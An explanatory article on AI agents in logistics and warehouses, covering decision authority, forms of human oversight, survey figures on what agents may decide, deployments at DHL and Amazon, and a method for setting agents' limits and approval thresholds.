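# AI agents in logistics and warehouses: decision authority, human oversight and reported gains

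## How logistics software works and what an AI agent adds

In logistics, an AI agent is software built on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write). The agent assesses a situation, chooses steps and carries them out through other software. Retailers, freight companies and warehouse operators use agents to rebook deliveries, correct stock records, chase suppliers and quote transport prices. Older logistics software also acts without human approval, but only in situations that its programmers described in advance. An agent isn't limited to those situations, so a company that installs one must set which decisions it may make and who checks them.

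Agents work on top of the systems a warehouse already has. A hypothetical example of a late truck shows what those systems do and where an agent fits.

### One late truck, three systems

A distributor has ordered 24 pallets of printer paper. The truck is due at the warehouse at 09:00 on Tuesday. At 07:40 the carrier emails that a road closure has delayed the driver, who now expects to arrive at about 14:00. The warehouse has three pallets of the paper left, and customer orders due to leave at 16:00 need five.

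A purchase begins in the company's ordering and accounting system, called an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. It holds the purchase order, the price, the promised date and the ledger that counts stock as an asset. The transport management system (TMS) plans, books and tracks shipments. The warehouse management system (WMS) records stock and assigns tasks, specifying which shelf a pallet goes to and which worker moves it. Drawing on more than eight years of work on logistics systems, Mello (2026) writes in *Agentic WMS* that one warehouse may store and ship goods for several "depositors", the companies that own them.

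Microsoft's *Warehouse handling of inbound loads for purchase and inbound shipment orders* describes how a delivery normally proceeds in Dynamics 365, the company's business software. The supplier confirms the purchase order. Someone creates a load record for the truck, or the software creates it from an advance shipment notice, the supplier's electronic list of what is on board. When the truck sets off, a coordinator at the receiving warehouse confirms the dispatch. At the dock, workers count the pallets in with mobile devices, and the WMS generates instructions for moving them into storage. Customer orders can now draw on the paper, but it doesn't appear in the inventory ledger until somebody posts the receipt, so anyone who checks only the ledger before then will conclude that the paper is missing.

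Products divide the work differently. Microsoft's *Plan appointments for a load*, a manual for an older product, puts dock appointments (a reserved time for a truck at a loading door) in the transport module, and the example follows it. At 08:00 on Tuesday the three systems look like this:

| System | What it holds | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| ERP | 24 pallets on order, due today; customer orders for five | What the company owes and owns, and what it has promised |
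| TMS | One load on the road; a dock appointment at 09:00 | Carrier, route and dock time |
| WMS | Three pallets in storage | Where goods go and who moves them |

Somebody still has to put three facts together: the afternoon orders are two pallets short, the truck is expected to arrive two hours before those orders leave, and the dock appointment is for the wrong time.

### Rules, optimisation and language models

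Software can help with this in three ways, and most warehouses use more than one of them.

A fixed rule triggers an action when a condition is met. By default, Microsoft's *Follow up on purchase orders by using the Procurement Agent (production-ready preview)* counts an order as delayed if some of the goods are still outstanding, the confirmed receipt date is earlier than today, and the order belongs to the current user. Rules take little computing power, give the same answer every time and are easy to inspect, but they can't account for anything their author left out. The paper delivery is due on Tuesday, so this rule only counts it as late on Wednesday, after the customer orders have gone.

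Optimisation algorithms search for the best value of something measurable, such as cost, within stated limits. A simple example is the textbook formula for how much to order at a time. If a company sells D units a year, pays K for each order and pays h to store one unit for a year, the cheapest order quantity is Q = √(2DK/h). With sales of 288 pallets a year, $50 per order and $50 to store a pallet for a year, Q is 24, which is why the truck carries 24 pallets. The formula assumes steady demand and does not account for disruptions such as a closed road.

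Finding routes for warehouse vehicles is a much harder calculation of the same kind. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as moving many vehicles to their goals without collisions. Each vehicle gets a new goal on arrival, and the aim is for the fleet to reach as many goals as possible in a given time. (Researchers in this field call each vehicle an "agent", which has nothing to do with language models.) The planner sometimes runs out of time, and the system then falls back on a simple rule, such as letting vehicles with clear paths proceed and holding the others where they are.

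Rules and optimisation steer most warehouse robots, without any language model. Industrial fleets of automated guided vehicles, which follow fixed routes, usually use simpler methods than those in the research. According to *Bridging Continuous-Time MAPF and Industrial AGV Fleet Coordination with Lazy Priority-Based Search* (Signorile, Carli and colleagues, 2026), each vehicle plans its route as though it were alone, and traffic software resolves conflicts with priority rules or by reserving stretches of route. Congestion and deadlocks become more frequent as such fleets grow. Some newer systems learn from data. In *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon Robotics trained models to support fleet coordination on the recorded movements of hundreds of thousands of robots. Those records contain positions and goals but no language. Language may come next, since Amazon has announced a team to build robots that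 follow spoken instructions, such as picking everything out of one tote and putting it in another.

Language models are useful when the input is free text or the answer depends on facts spread across several systems. *Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in live use at Amazon that handles stock tickets for expired goods, damage, recalls and audits. An existing scanning process deals with about 80% of these tickets. For the other 20%, a person at a desk used to spend about six minutes per ticket reading the request, looking up the stock and working out which items qualified. The agent now does the reading and looking up.

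Language models also have weaknesses that the older methods don't. They make arithmetic mistakes, so Eluna has its model write short programs that do the comparisons. They also make mistakes when following long procedures. Liu and colleagues tested one model on a conveyor-fault procedure of 63 linked steps and counted how often it got every action in a case right. The model beat a smaller reference model by 129.5% when it was given the whole procedure at once, and by 158% when it was given each step's details only on reaching that step.

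### What an agent does with the late truck

Supply chain researchers have built software agents for decades, mostly with handwritten rules and fixed message formats. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) describes newer agents as running a continuous loop of perception, reasoning and action. For the paper truck, the loop has five steps.

The agent first reads the event, here the carrier's email, and matches it to the load and the purchase order. It can't interpret every email. Microsoft's *Explain the capabilities of the Supplier Communications Agent* describes how that agent leaves a supplier's message for a person when the intent is unclear. This is a small example of escalation, which means handing a case to a person because it falls outside the agent's limits.

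Next, the agent looks up which customer orders need the paper in the ERP system, how much is in stock in the WMS and which dock times are free in the TMS. A short program subtracts three from five. Microsoft sells an agent that does a version of this step. According to Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)*, it checks a supplier's change against stock, production and customer deliveries and labels the change as having an impact or not. The purchaser then decides what to do.

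The third step is choosing an action. Suppose 14:00 is taken but 14:30 is open. The agent could book 14:30 and have workers take two pallets straight from the truck to the outgoing orders. It could also pay $180 for a van to bring two pallets from the company's other warehouse, or send three pallets today and two tomorrow. The company's written procedure gives priority to an open dock time on the same day if at least an hour remains before departure. Booking 14:30 leaves ninety minutes, so the agent chooses that option.

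The agent then calls the software that carries out the choice. The language model only produces text, in this case a request with a load number and a new time. Ordinary code passes the request to the TMS, which can check it as it would a clerk's entry, for instance by rejecting a time that another truck has already taken. A second request gives the WMS the destination for the two pallets.

Finally, the agent records its actions and their results. Eluna's agent checks earlier findings before each investigation and adds its own afterwards, so it doesn't investigate the same fault twice. The entries expire after a set time so that an old finding doesn't stop the agent from looking again when it should. If the carrier writes at noon that the truck will be even later, the loop starts again.

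A product with "agent" in its name may use a language model for only some of the five steps. Microsoft's follow-up tool finds late orders using fixed criteria and uses a language model only to write the email to the supplier.

### Authority and autonomy

Two companies could install the same agent and let it do very different things with a truck. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish an agent's authority, which is the set of decisions it is permitted to make, from its autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice.

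Suppose one company lets its agent rebook docks, change carriers, order replacement stock and pay for emergency vans, but a planner must approve every action. That agent has wide authority and little autonomy. A second company's agent may only move dock appointments at one site to another free time on the same day. It has narrow authority but high autonomy, because it makes these changes overnight with nobody watching.

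Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, draw a similar map for public offices. One corner is a "supertool", which can change official records but waits for a person to trigger each step. Another is a monitor that runs unattended but can only read. Their second dimension is "agency", meaning what a system can see and affect. This differs slightly from authority, because an agent's login may let it do far more than the company has permitted. They also note that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, regardless of who approved it. Someone can move a dock appointment back in a minute, but the $180 is harder to recover once the van has left.

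*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice developers make separately from an agent's capability. They can require a capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a limited one run alone on a simple task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction for companies, where an assessment of what an agent can do informs but does not determine how much autonomy it receives. Amazon's descriptions of Eluna show different levels of autonomy. Amazon first presented the project as a system that recommends actions to operators. In the ticket work that Liu and colleagues describe, the agent itself submits the request to fetch the items, and the warehouse worker does the remaining physical inspection.

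An agent's autonomy in practice can also differ from what the company designed. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", where users approve actions without much care. A planner who accepts forty proposals in a row without reading them has given the agent more independence than the company intended.

### Three forms of oversight for one decision

A company sets an agent's autonomy through oversight, which takes three main forms. The decision to move the paper truck to 14:30 can go through any of them.

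Under approval before action, also called human in the loop, a person must accept the agent's decision before it takes effect. At 07:42, the agent proposes a 14:30 slot. The dock supervisor is busy with another truck and reads and accepts the proposal at 08:20. Nothing changes in the TMS until the supervisor accepts, and if another carrier books the slot in the meantime, the agent has to start again.

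With a human on the loop, the agent acts within limits while a person monitors it and can intervene. It books the new time at 07:42, and the change appears on the supervisor's screen. The supervisor may know that the crew for that door finishes at two. If someone is watching the screen, there are several hours to cancel the booking.

Report after action means the agent acts first and a person reviews the record later. The supervisor reads on Wednesday morning that the agent moved the truck. If that was a bad choice, it is too late to fix it for Tuesday's orders, but the supervisor can still change the limits for the next late truck.

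Microsoft's follow-up tool lets administrators choose whether a person reviews emails to suppliers before they are sent. By default, a person reviews the drafted email, edits it if needed and sends it from their own address. If an administrator turns on automatic sending, the agent sends the email from its own address before anyone has reviewed it. A footer then becomes compulsory, and it can state that AI helped write the email.

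These arrangements have no standard names. Feng and colleagues use "observer" for a person who oversees the most autonomous agents and can read the activity log or shut the whole agent down, but cannot change what it is doing. Safin and Balta use "observer" for someone who can intervene. A company that reports having "a human on the loop" may mean either, and the difference matters to a supervisor who wants to cancel one booking and leave the rest running.

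Escalation can accompany any of the three forms. Safin and Balta distinguish escalation, which happens only when the agent judges that it should not go on, from a checkpoint, which is a pause at a fixed step however good the agent's work looks. Escalation therefore depends on the agent recognizing when to stop. If the TMS shows no free dock time before 16:00, for example, the paper agent should stop and pass the case to the supervisor. A company can also treat parts of one decision differently, letting the agent move the appointment on its own but having a planner approve the $180 for the van.

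## What companies let logistics agents decide

Companies are much more willing to let an agent move stock or correct a record than to let it make a promise to a customer or spend money. The broadest evidence comes from a survey by the Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Mecalux, which sells warehouse automation. It covered nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehousing professionals in 21 countries, and the results came out in November 2026.

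According to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational* (2026), AI agents make decisions about inventory movements without human approval in 51% of uses and correct data without approval in 42%. Only 22% of the agents may make commitments to customers, and 12% may make financial decisions.

### What separates the four kinds of decision

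The late truck of printer paper could involve all four. Sending two pallets straight from the truck to the outgoing orders is an inventory movement. If a worker reports that water has ruined one of the three pallets in storage, changing the count in the WMS from three to two is a data correction. Telling a customer that the paper will leave at 16:00 is a commitment, and paying $180 for the van is a financial decision.

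These decisions are technically similar, since in each case the agent sends a short request or message that other people and programs act on. Writing a promise to a customer is no harder for a language model than working out which pallet to move, and is probably easier. Companies allow stock movements more than twice as often as customer commitments, probably because of the consequences of a mistake rather than the agents' ability.

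A misplaced pallet usually takes someone a few minutes to move with a forklift, and the company that made the mistake bears the cost. Mistakes that reach customers are harder to undo. A customer wrongly told that a paper delivery is coming may call in a printing crew and lose a day, which an apology can't restore. Spending is also hard to reverse, because a carrier that sends a van for $180 will expect payment even if nobody needed the paper.

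Data corrections fit this pattern less neatly. A wrong number takes a second to change back if the WMS has kept the old one, but other software acts on the wrong number in the meantime. If the agent records 30 pallets of paper where there are three, the ordering system doesn't buy more, and the company runs out a week later. A worker who finds an empty shelf notices a wrong movement at once, but a wrong count can go unnoticed until somebody counts the stock. In a warehouse that stores goods for several depositors, the error also changes what another company believes it owns. Fixing a misspelled street name is a data correction too, though, and the 42% doesn't separate trivial corrections from serious ones.

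Financial decisions are also hard to separate from other kinds. An agent that moves stock uses paid labour, and one that picks a faster delivery service spends money even if its owner classes the choice as a transport decision. Agents at the American broker C.H. Robinson quote freight prices, and each quote is both a promise to a customer and a financial decision.

### What the percentages count

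The percentages are shares of agent uses. One company can account for several uses, and an agent that moves ten thousand pallets a month counts the same as one that moves ten. The four figures add up to 127%, so some agents may make more than one kind of decision.

In the 88% of cases where agents have no financial authority, a company may have forbidden its agent to spend money, or it may use the agent for work that doesn't involve money, such as choosing a shelf. The 12% figure therefore doesn't show how often companies considered financial authority and refused it.

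The survey's results on stock and data cover decisions that agents make without human approval, while its results on customers and money cover decisions that agents have permission to make. The second group may include agents whose proposals a person must still accept. If so, fewer than 12% of agents spend money without human approval.

The most common form of oversight in the survey is human-on-the-loop supervision. This fits the high figures for stock and data, where a supervisor often has time to reverse a bad decision. However, this category does not specify how closely the supervisor watches or how much they can stop.

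### Recent deployments and reported gains

About three in four applications have been at their current stage for less than a year, so most haven't been through a full year of busy and quiet seasons at their present scale. This figure can include older agents, such as one that ran as a pilot for two years and expanded to the whole warehouse eight months ago. The lab and Mecalux advise companies to review results over the first 12 to 24 months before deciding whether to expand or stop an application.

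The survey asked about agents and about generative AI, which produces text and other content and may do nothing further with it. The answers for the two are close:

| Finding | Generative AI | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations reporting large-scale deployment or full integration | 61% | 56% |
| Uses with at least moderate improvement in their target measure | 87% | 81% |
| Uses with significant gains that the company has quantified and documented | 39% | 36% |
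| Share reporting significant, documented gains: companies with comprehensive, enforced AI governance | 51% | 46% |
| The same share in companies without it | 26% | 23% |

The second and third rows cover uses that respondents described in detail. For agents, those rows differ by 45 percentage points, so nearly half of these uses have brought an improvement that is either modest or undocumented. An undocumented gain may still be real, as when a supervisor no longer spends the morning on the phone. But without a record of earlier performance, the company can't tell how much of the change came from the agent and how much from a quiet month.

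Among respondents who could estimate the gain, the typical figure was around 20% on the main target measure, which differs from use to use. Amazon's stock tickets used to take a person about six minutes each, so a 20% saving there would be about 72 seconds a ticket. The value of a 20% fall in stock errors would depend on how many errors there were to begin with. The 20% figure may also overstate the gain across all respondents, because those who could estimate a gain are more likely to have had one worth measuring.

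Companies in the survey with comprehensive AI governance, meaning rules for the use of AI that they actively enforce, are about twice as likely to report significant, documented gains. The difference remains after controlling for deployment status, region, industry and budget, so larger budgets alone don't explain it. The lab and Mecalux still describe the link as an association, without proof that governance causes the gains.

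One reason for caution is that the result depends partly on documentation. A company that enforces its rules on AI probably also makes its staff record what the AI achieved. Two warehouses could save the same number of hours, and only the one with stricter record-keeping would count as a success. Governance may well help in other ways, for instance by stopping a bad use early, but it is unclear from the doubling how much of the difference comes from better performance rather than better record-keeping.

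In the survey, 40% of respondents name integration with older systems as the main constraint on expanding generative AI, and 54% believe that better connections to WMS and ERP software would do most to speed up adoption. More than half of organisations (56%) report that AI has mainly shifted employees towards higher-value tasks, while 11% report fewer staff and 9% report more. Most are training warehouse-floor staff (73%) and creating technical roles (61%). The respondents are supply chain and warehousing professionals, and floor workers might describe these "higher-value tasks" differently.

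### Who answered and who asked

All of this is self-reported, and the person who answered for a company may be the one who bought the agent. People also differ in what they call an agent. A manager could reasonably use the word for a scheduling program with no language model.

If the 2,000 respondents were a random sample, a figure near 50% would have a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Selection bias is a bigger concern. The first edition of the survey, MIT and Mecalux's *2025人工智能在仓储领域中的应用状况研究报告* (2025), drew respondents from companies with 100 to more than 5,000 employees, and the largest group worked at companies with 1,000 to 4,999. Only 5% worked for companies with annual revenue under $10 million. The organisers deliberately sought organisations with meaningful levels of warehouse activity and technology adoption. If they recruited the same way in 2026, the 56%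 with large-scale or fully integrated agents would describe fairly large companies already inclined to use technology, and would be weak evidence about small firms that use little of it.

Publicity for the 2025 edition gives different adoption figures. Mecalux (2025) announced that 60% of warehouses had integrated AI. MIT CTL's *State of AI in Warehousing Report*, a web page from the lab's parent body, the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, reports that nine in ten organisations already use AI and machine learning. Both can be true if many organisations use AI somewhere without building it into their warehouses. Neither figure is a suitable baseline for the 56%, because the 2025 questions covered machine learning of every kind, including demand forecasts and robotic picking. The 2025 survey also put the payback period at two to three years. If agents take that long to pay for themselves,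 most of those in the 2026 survey probably have not yet done so.

Mecalux has a commercial interest in the answers, since a finding that customers want better-connected warehouse software could help its business. According to MIT CTL's *Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab*, Mecalux supports the research, and the partnership is a "cornerstone" of the lab. MIT CTL (2026) also announced a simulator, developed with Mecalux, that recommends how much stock to hold in each of a company's warehouses.

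A seller would be unlikely to advertise some of the other findings, such as that only about a third of agent uses have significant, documented gains. MIT CTL's *Roundtable*, the programme for an industry meeting that opened on the day of the announcement, goes further and warns that claims about these technologies are running ahead of the evidence. The survey is probably more reliable on the order of the four kinds of decision than on the size of the gains, because respondents have little reason to understate their agents' financial authority, while almost everyone likes to report that a purchase worked.

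### Phone calls, stock tickets and shift plans

A category such as "inventory movements" covers many different arrangements, so individual deployments show more precisely what an agent does alone and where a person takes over.

DHL Supply Chain, the contract logistics division of DHL Group, uses agents from the start-up HappyRobot to talk on the phone and answer emails. DHL (2025) reported that agents were already in use in several regions. They schedule appointments, call drivers to check the status of a transport, and coordinate urgent warehouse work. The agents handle these conversations autonomously, which leaves employees more time for exceptions.

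An appointment is a commitment to someone outside the company. Whether it belongs with the survey's 22% depends on whether it is with the haulier delivering the goods, which is a supplier, or the shop expecting them, which is a customer. A wrong appointment does less harm than a wrong price, because a truck may wait or come back the next day, and a phone call can often prevent the delay. DHL doesn't give the limits of the agents' authority, such as whether they may offer a slot outside normal hours or waive the fee for a missed appointment.

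The deployments "target" hundreds of thousands of emails and millions of voice minutes a year. Two million minutes would be about 33,000 hours, roughly the annual working time of 18 full-time employees at 1,800 hours each. These targets indicate the intended volume of work but don't measure results, since many of the calls could end with the wrong appointment. DHL reports less manual effort and quicker responses but gives no figure for either.

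Amazon's Project Eluna started with less autonomy. In its October 2025 announcement, Amazon described managers who watch dozens of dashboards while handling breakdowns and moving staff. A manager would ask Eluna where to shift people to avoid a bottleneck, and Eluna would make a recommendation based on live and past data. Amazon planned to pilot it at one fulfilment centre in Tennessee during that year's holiday season, starting with package sorting. Automated Warehouse's *Amazon testing Blue Jay robot to simplify warehouse operations* adds that Eluna would eventually help plan staff rotations that are easier on workers' bodies.

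Eluna handles the stock tickets that Liu and colleagues described in 2026 on its own. Amazon could sensibly allow this while keeping Eluna as an adviser on moving staff, because staffing mistakes can do more harm. A needless request to fetch a box for inspection wastes a few minutes, but moving ten people off the sorting line at the wrong time can hold up a whole shift. Eluna's autonomy on tickets therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Amazon has promoted it from adviser to decision-maker.

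IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting, describes Amazon's tests of programs that decide which jobs warehouse employees should do. One program calculates staffing plans, another recommends moving people between areas, and a third tracks attendance in support roles. The article doesn't present them as language-model agents. Some managers ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to switch the automation off or found ways round it. They argued that warehouse conditions change too fast for an algorithm to account for.

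The managers weren't always defending better judgement. Amazon's internal documents describe sites that kept more staff than they needed and concealed hours by editing time records. According to one document, recommendations alone were not enough, and old habits would weaken even the best model. Another listed enforcement as the goal for 2026. Amazon disputes the account. A spokesperson said the company was testing the technology at a small number of US warehouses, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and one of the quoted documents was an early planning paper. Internal plans included a rollout to dozens of sites and projected savings of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which Amazon calls a theoretical estimate.

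According to an internal planning document, Amazon could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers had to follow it. This argument has some merit, because if managers accept only the recommendations they already agree with, good results are weak evidence of the software's accuracy. But forcing every site to comply would leave no sites where managers decide on their own, and so nothing to compare the results with. Enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and leaving the rest to managers would give a fairer comparison.

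Agents make spending decisions less often, but Amazon sells a tool that does. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) describes the tool, which is for independent merchants on Amazon's site. It can monitor a merchant's business around the clock and carry out routine restocking and price changes within limits the merchant sets, and it keeps a record of its actions. These powers amount to financial authority, because restocking ties up cash and a price below cost loses money on every sale. The division of risk is unusual because Amazon supplies the agent while the merchant chooses the limits and owns the stock.

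| Deployment | What the software does alone | What people decide | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHL Supply Chain | Holds calls, answers emails, schedules appointments | Exceptions | In use in several regions, November 2025 |
| Eluna, package sorting | Recommends where to move staff | Whether to move them | One-site pilot planned for late 2025 |
| Eluna, stock tickets | Looks up stock and requests the items | The result of the physical inspection | Live use, 2026 |
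| Amazon staffing programs | Calculate and recommend staffing | Final staffing, according to Amazon | Test at a few US sites, July 2026 |
| Amazon Seller Assistant | Restocks and changes prices within limits | The limits | Available to sellers, September 2026 |

### Expectations for 2028

Many organisations expect AI to become much more independent than this. In the 2026 survey, 57% expect it to "make or execute" over a quarter of the operational decisions in their warehouses on its own by 2028, though that threshold is easier to reach than it sounds.

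A warehouse might make 1,000 decisions a day, 800 of them about where to put a pallet. Software that makes 260 of those 800 decisions handles more than a quarter of the total without changing a customer's order or spending any money. Ordinary warehouse management system rules already choose storage places in many warehouses, so a respondent who counts them as AI might have reached the threshold years ago. "Make or execute" is also broad, because carrying out a decision takes less judgement than making one.

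Of the companies that have fully integrated these technologies, 70% expect to pass a quarter. Their experience gives the forecast some weight, but they have also committed most heavily, which gives them a reason to expect success whatever the evidence. Spending plans are consistent with the forecast. Of all organisations in the survey, 90% expect to raise their AI investment over the next two to three years, and 29% expect to raise it by more than a quarter. The 90% is only slightly higher than the previous year's 87%.

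Companies that sell logistics services and advice are also optimistic. MHW Magazine's *Logistics enters new AI era as systems begin acting autonomously* reports on DHL's latest Logistics Trend Radar, a forecast published every two years. In the September 2026 edition, DHL says agents could anticipate stock shortages, reroute shipments around disruptions and adjust transport capacity in real time. These tasks go well beyond the calls and appointments DHL described ten months earlier, and DHL stresses the need for human oversight in the same forecast. Gibson (2026), in *Top AI trends transforming warehousing*, reports that the research firm Gartner believes warehousing has reached a turning point because labour is short, companies can start with less capital at risk, and the technology is mature enough for daily work. These are reasons to expect more automation in general, but they don't show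 whether a company will let an agent promise a delivery date.

Companies can drop even a working system quickly. In the announcement that introduced Eluna, Amazon also presented Blue Jay, a set of coordinated robotic arms that it was testing at a site in South Carolina. Blue Jay could already handle about 75% of the types of item stored at Amazon's sites, and the company expected it to become a core technology for same-day delivery. Four months later, Amazon added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay in operations, although the underlying technology would continue to support employees in its network. By June 2026, Amazon had unveiled a newer machine, a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts (BNN Bloomberg, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026).

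Companies are still working out how much to delegate to agents. For its November 2026 meeting, MIT CTL asked shippers, logistics providers and warehouse operators to share their experience, including AI projects they had stopped. The documents they were to produce together included a set of rules for how far agents may act on their own.

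## Setting the limits of an agent's authority

A company can set an agent's authority in five steps. It lists the decisions the agent could make, rates the damage a mistake in each would do, chooses a form of oversight, writes down the limits, and builds them into the software that carries out the agent's requests. A company that skips the first four steps may end up giving the agent whatever access its login has.

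### List the decisions and rate them

The list should break jobs into separate decisions. Deloitte's *Agentic AI in supply chain management* describes an agent that responds to disruptions by rerouting shipments, reallocating stock, expediting orders or switching suppliers. A company might let an agent reallocate stock but never switch suppliers, so each decision needs its own line. The paper distributor would split "deal with late trucks" into moving a dock appointment, correcting a stock count, hiring a van, promising a customer a delivery time and ordering more paper.

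Consultants often sort decisions by where an agent would be most useful. BCG's *From Copilots to Enterprise Transformation* (2026) sorts supply chain decisions by value and frequency. BCG would fully automate frequent, low-value decisions, such as checking freight invoices, assigning carrier pickups and correcting master data (standing facts that other software relies on, such as how many boxes fit on a pallet). This helps a company choose where to start, but it doesn't account for the damage a mistake can do. If an agent records 400 boxes to a pallet when there are 40, every later order and storage plan for that product will be wrong.

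The rating should therefore cover how much money the company could permanently lose, whether someone can undo the action, how long an error takes to show, and whether the action affects people outside the company. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also considers whether an agent can access outside systems in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to move, with one that emails outsiders.

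The time before an error shows deserves its own column in a warehouse, because a reversible mistake can become permanent while nobody knows about it. Here is how the paper distributor might rate six decisions, with invented figures:

| Decision | Loss the company can't recover | Can someone undo it? | Time before an error shows | Effect on outsiders | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a dock appointment on the same day | $50 | Yes, until the truck arrives | Hours | A driver may wait | Agent acts, supervisor can cancel |
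| Correct a stock count by up to two pallets | $100 | Yes, but other software may have used the number | Days or weeks | A depositor's records may be wrong | Agent acts, staff recount a sample next day |
| Hire a van for $180 | $180 | No, once it has left | Hours | The carrier expects payment | Agent acts, planner sees the booking |
| Promise a customer a delivery time | $400 | No, once the customer relies on it | Hours or days | The customer may lose a day's work | Approval before action |
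| Order 24 pallets of paper | $600 | Partly, for a return fee | Days | The supplier prepares the goods | Approval before action |
| Change a supplier's bank details | A whole payment | Rarely | Weeks | The supplier goes unpaid | Forbidden |

### Choose a form of oversight

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, uses an agent to handle internal IT requests and sets the level of oversight by type of request. According to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026), Dayos assesses each type for severity, reversibility and whether a person could feasibly oversee it. The agent resets passwords on its own, and Dayos audits that work every two weeks. For moderately severe problems, the agent proposes a fix and waits for approval. It can't act on the most severe requests, which include changes to permissions.

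Monitoring with a right to intervene is a middle option between automatic action and approval, but it only works if a person can notice the mistake before it becomes permanent. The dock supervisor has hours to cancel the paper truck's new appointment. When a van leaves ten minutes after it is booked, the planner has almost no chance to step in and in effect only learns of the booking after the fact.

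The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent that has misread an email may also misjudge how risky its response is. The agencies' general advice to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is stricter than current practice, since 12% of agents in the MIT and Mecalux survey have financial authority.

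### When approval pays for itself

The distributor can use a simple calculation to decide which actions need approval. Let p be the chance that the agent makes a bad decision, and L the loss that the company can't recover from it. If nobody reviews the decision, the average loss is p × L. A reviewer catches a share d of bad decisions, which leaves an average loss of (1 − d) × p × L, but each review costs c in staff time and delay. Approval is cheaper when

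c + (1 − d) × p × L < p × L, which simplifies to p × L × d > c.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of decisions are bad, a reviewer catches 70% of those, and each review costs $3 ($2 for three minutes of a supervisor's time and $1 for the delay). For a possible loss of $400, approval saves 0.02 × $400 × 0.7 = $5.60 on average, which is more than the review costs. For a loss of $100 it saves only $1.40, so the company does better to let the agent act. Approval breaks even at a loss of about $214. By this calculation, the $180 van doesn't need a planner's approval, which would save only $2.52.

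L is often very different from the price. If a supplier takes back a $400 order for a $100 fee, L is $100. Moving a dock appointment costs nothing in itself, but L could be large if a refrigerated load spoils while the truck waits.

The cost of a review also varies with the situation. On the morning of the late truck, the supervisor took 38 minutes to accept the 14:30 slot. If there was a 10% chance of losing that slot to another carrier, and losing it would have cost $150 in late orders, the wait added $15 to the cost of the review. Reviewers also add to the cost when they reject good decisions. The share of bad decisions they catch, d, may fall as the number of requests grows. If a tired planner catches 20% of bad decisions instead of 70%, requiring approval isn't worth the cost until the possible loss reaches $750.

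Quality engineers have long made a similar comparison for incoming goods. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the statistician W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule, by which the cheapest policy, under certain conditions, is to inspect either every item or none. The same rule applies to an agent if p, L, d and c are equal for every decision in a group, because reviewing only half of the decisions then halves both the savings and the cost. A company should still check a random sample of the decisions it lets through, because otherwise it can't tell whether p has changed.

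The probability p is hardest to estimate for rare events. Suppose one purchase in 5,000 goes so badly wrong that the company loses $20,000. Approval would then save an average of $2.80 per purchase, less than the $3 it costs. If the true rate is one in 2,500, approval saves $5.60 and is worth the cost. The company would need records of tens of thousands of purchases to tell these rates apart.

An error-free record isn't enough to decide how much authority an agent should have either. Michel Baudin's manufacturing blog (2017) discusses a supplier whose first 1,000 parts have no defects. A simple estimate from that record gives a 100% chance that the next delivery will be perfect, which is too high. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely. After n decisions without an error, it gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next one is bad, which is 8.3%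 after ten decisions and 1% after 98.

A company is better off guarding against rare, very large losses with a fixed amount above which a person always decides, whatever the formula gives. The formula compares averages, and a small distributor may not survive one $20,000 loss long enough to recover it through savings on other purchases.

### Write the limits

The first step is to list the permitted actions, and the software should refuse anything not on the list. The distributor's agent may move an appointment to a free time at the same site on the same day. It may not cancel an appointment or move a truck that belongs to another depositor.

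A limit on the value of each action caps the loss from a single mistake. For example, an agent may hire a van for up to $200 but must refer a quote of $350 to the planner. The company has to define what counts toward the limit, because a van quoted at $180 "plus waiting time" can end up costing $260.

A list of approved suppliers and carriers covers risks that a price limit misses, such as an uninsured carrier or a fake company with a low quote. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a security system for agents, combines both limits in an example of an administrator who lets an office agent pay at most $5,000, and only to vendors already on file.

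Escalation conditions set out when the agent must stop and ask. Ordinary code can test many of them, such as whether the TMS shows no free dock time before 16:00, a count differs from the ledger by more than two pallets, or a quote is more than twice the usual price. IMDA's example is a delivery route twice as long as the median distance. Other conditions, such as an ambiguous email, depend on the agent's own reading and are less reliable. The company also needs to decide what happens if nobody answers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop by default when uncertain, but for the paper truck, stopping could mean that the 16:00 orders leave two pallets short.

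### Limits on totals and speed

A limit per action doesn't restrict how often the agent acts. Suppose a company lets an agent transfer up to $200 of stock between sites at a time. At 500 transfers a day, the agent can put $100,000 of stock in the wrong place every day without breaking its limit. The company would still own the goods, so it wouldn't lose the whole $100,000, but all of that stock is exposed to the agent's mistakes.

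The approval formula doesn't solve this problem. Even if the company lost the full $200 on every bad transfer, approval would save $2.80 per transfer and cost $3, so under the formula all 500 would go through without approval. With a 2% error rate, that would mean about ten bad transfers and a loss of at most $2,000 a day. But the errors may have a common cause. IMDA warns that one invented stock figure could lead other agents to order far too much or too little. If the transfer agent relies on a wrong count, most of the day's 500 transfers could be wrong at once.

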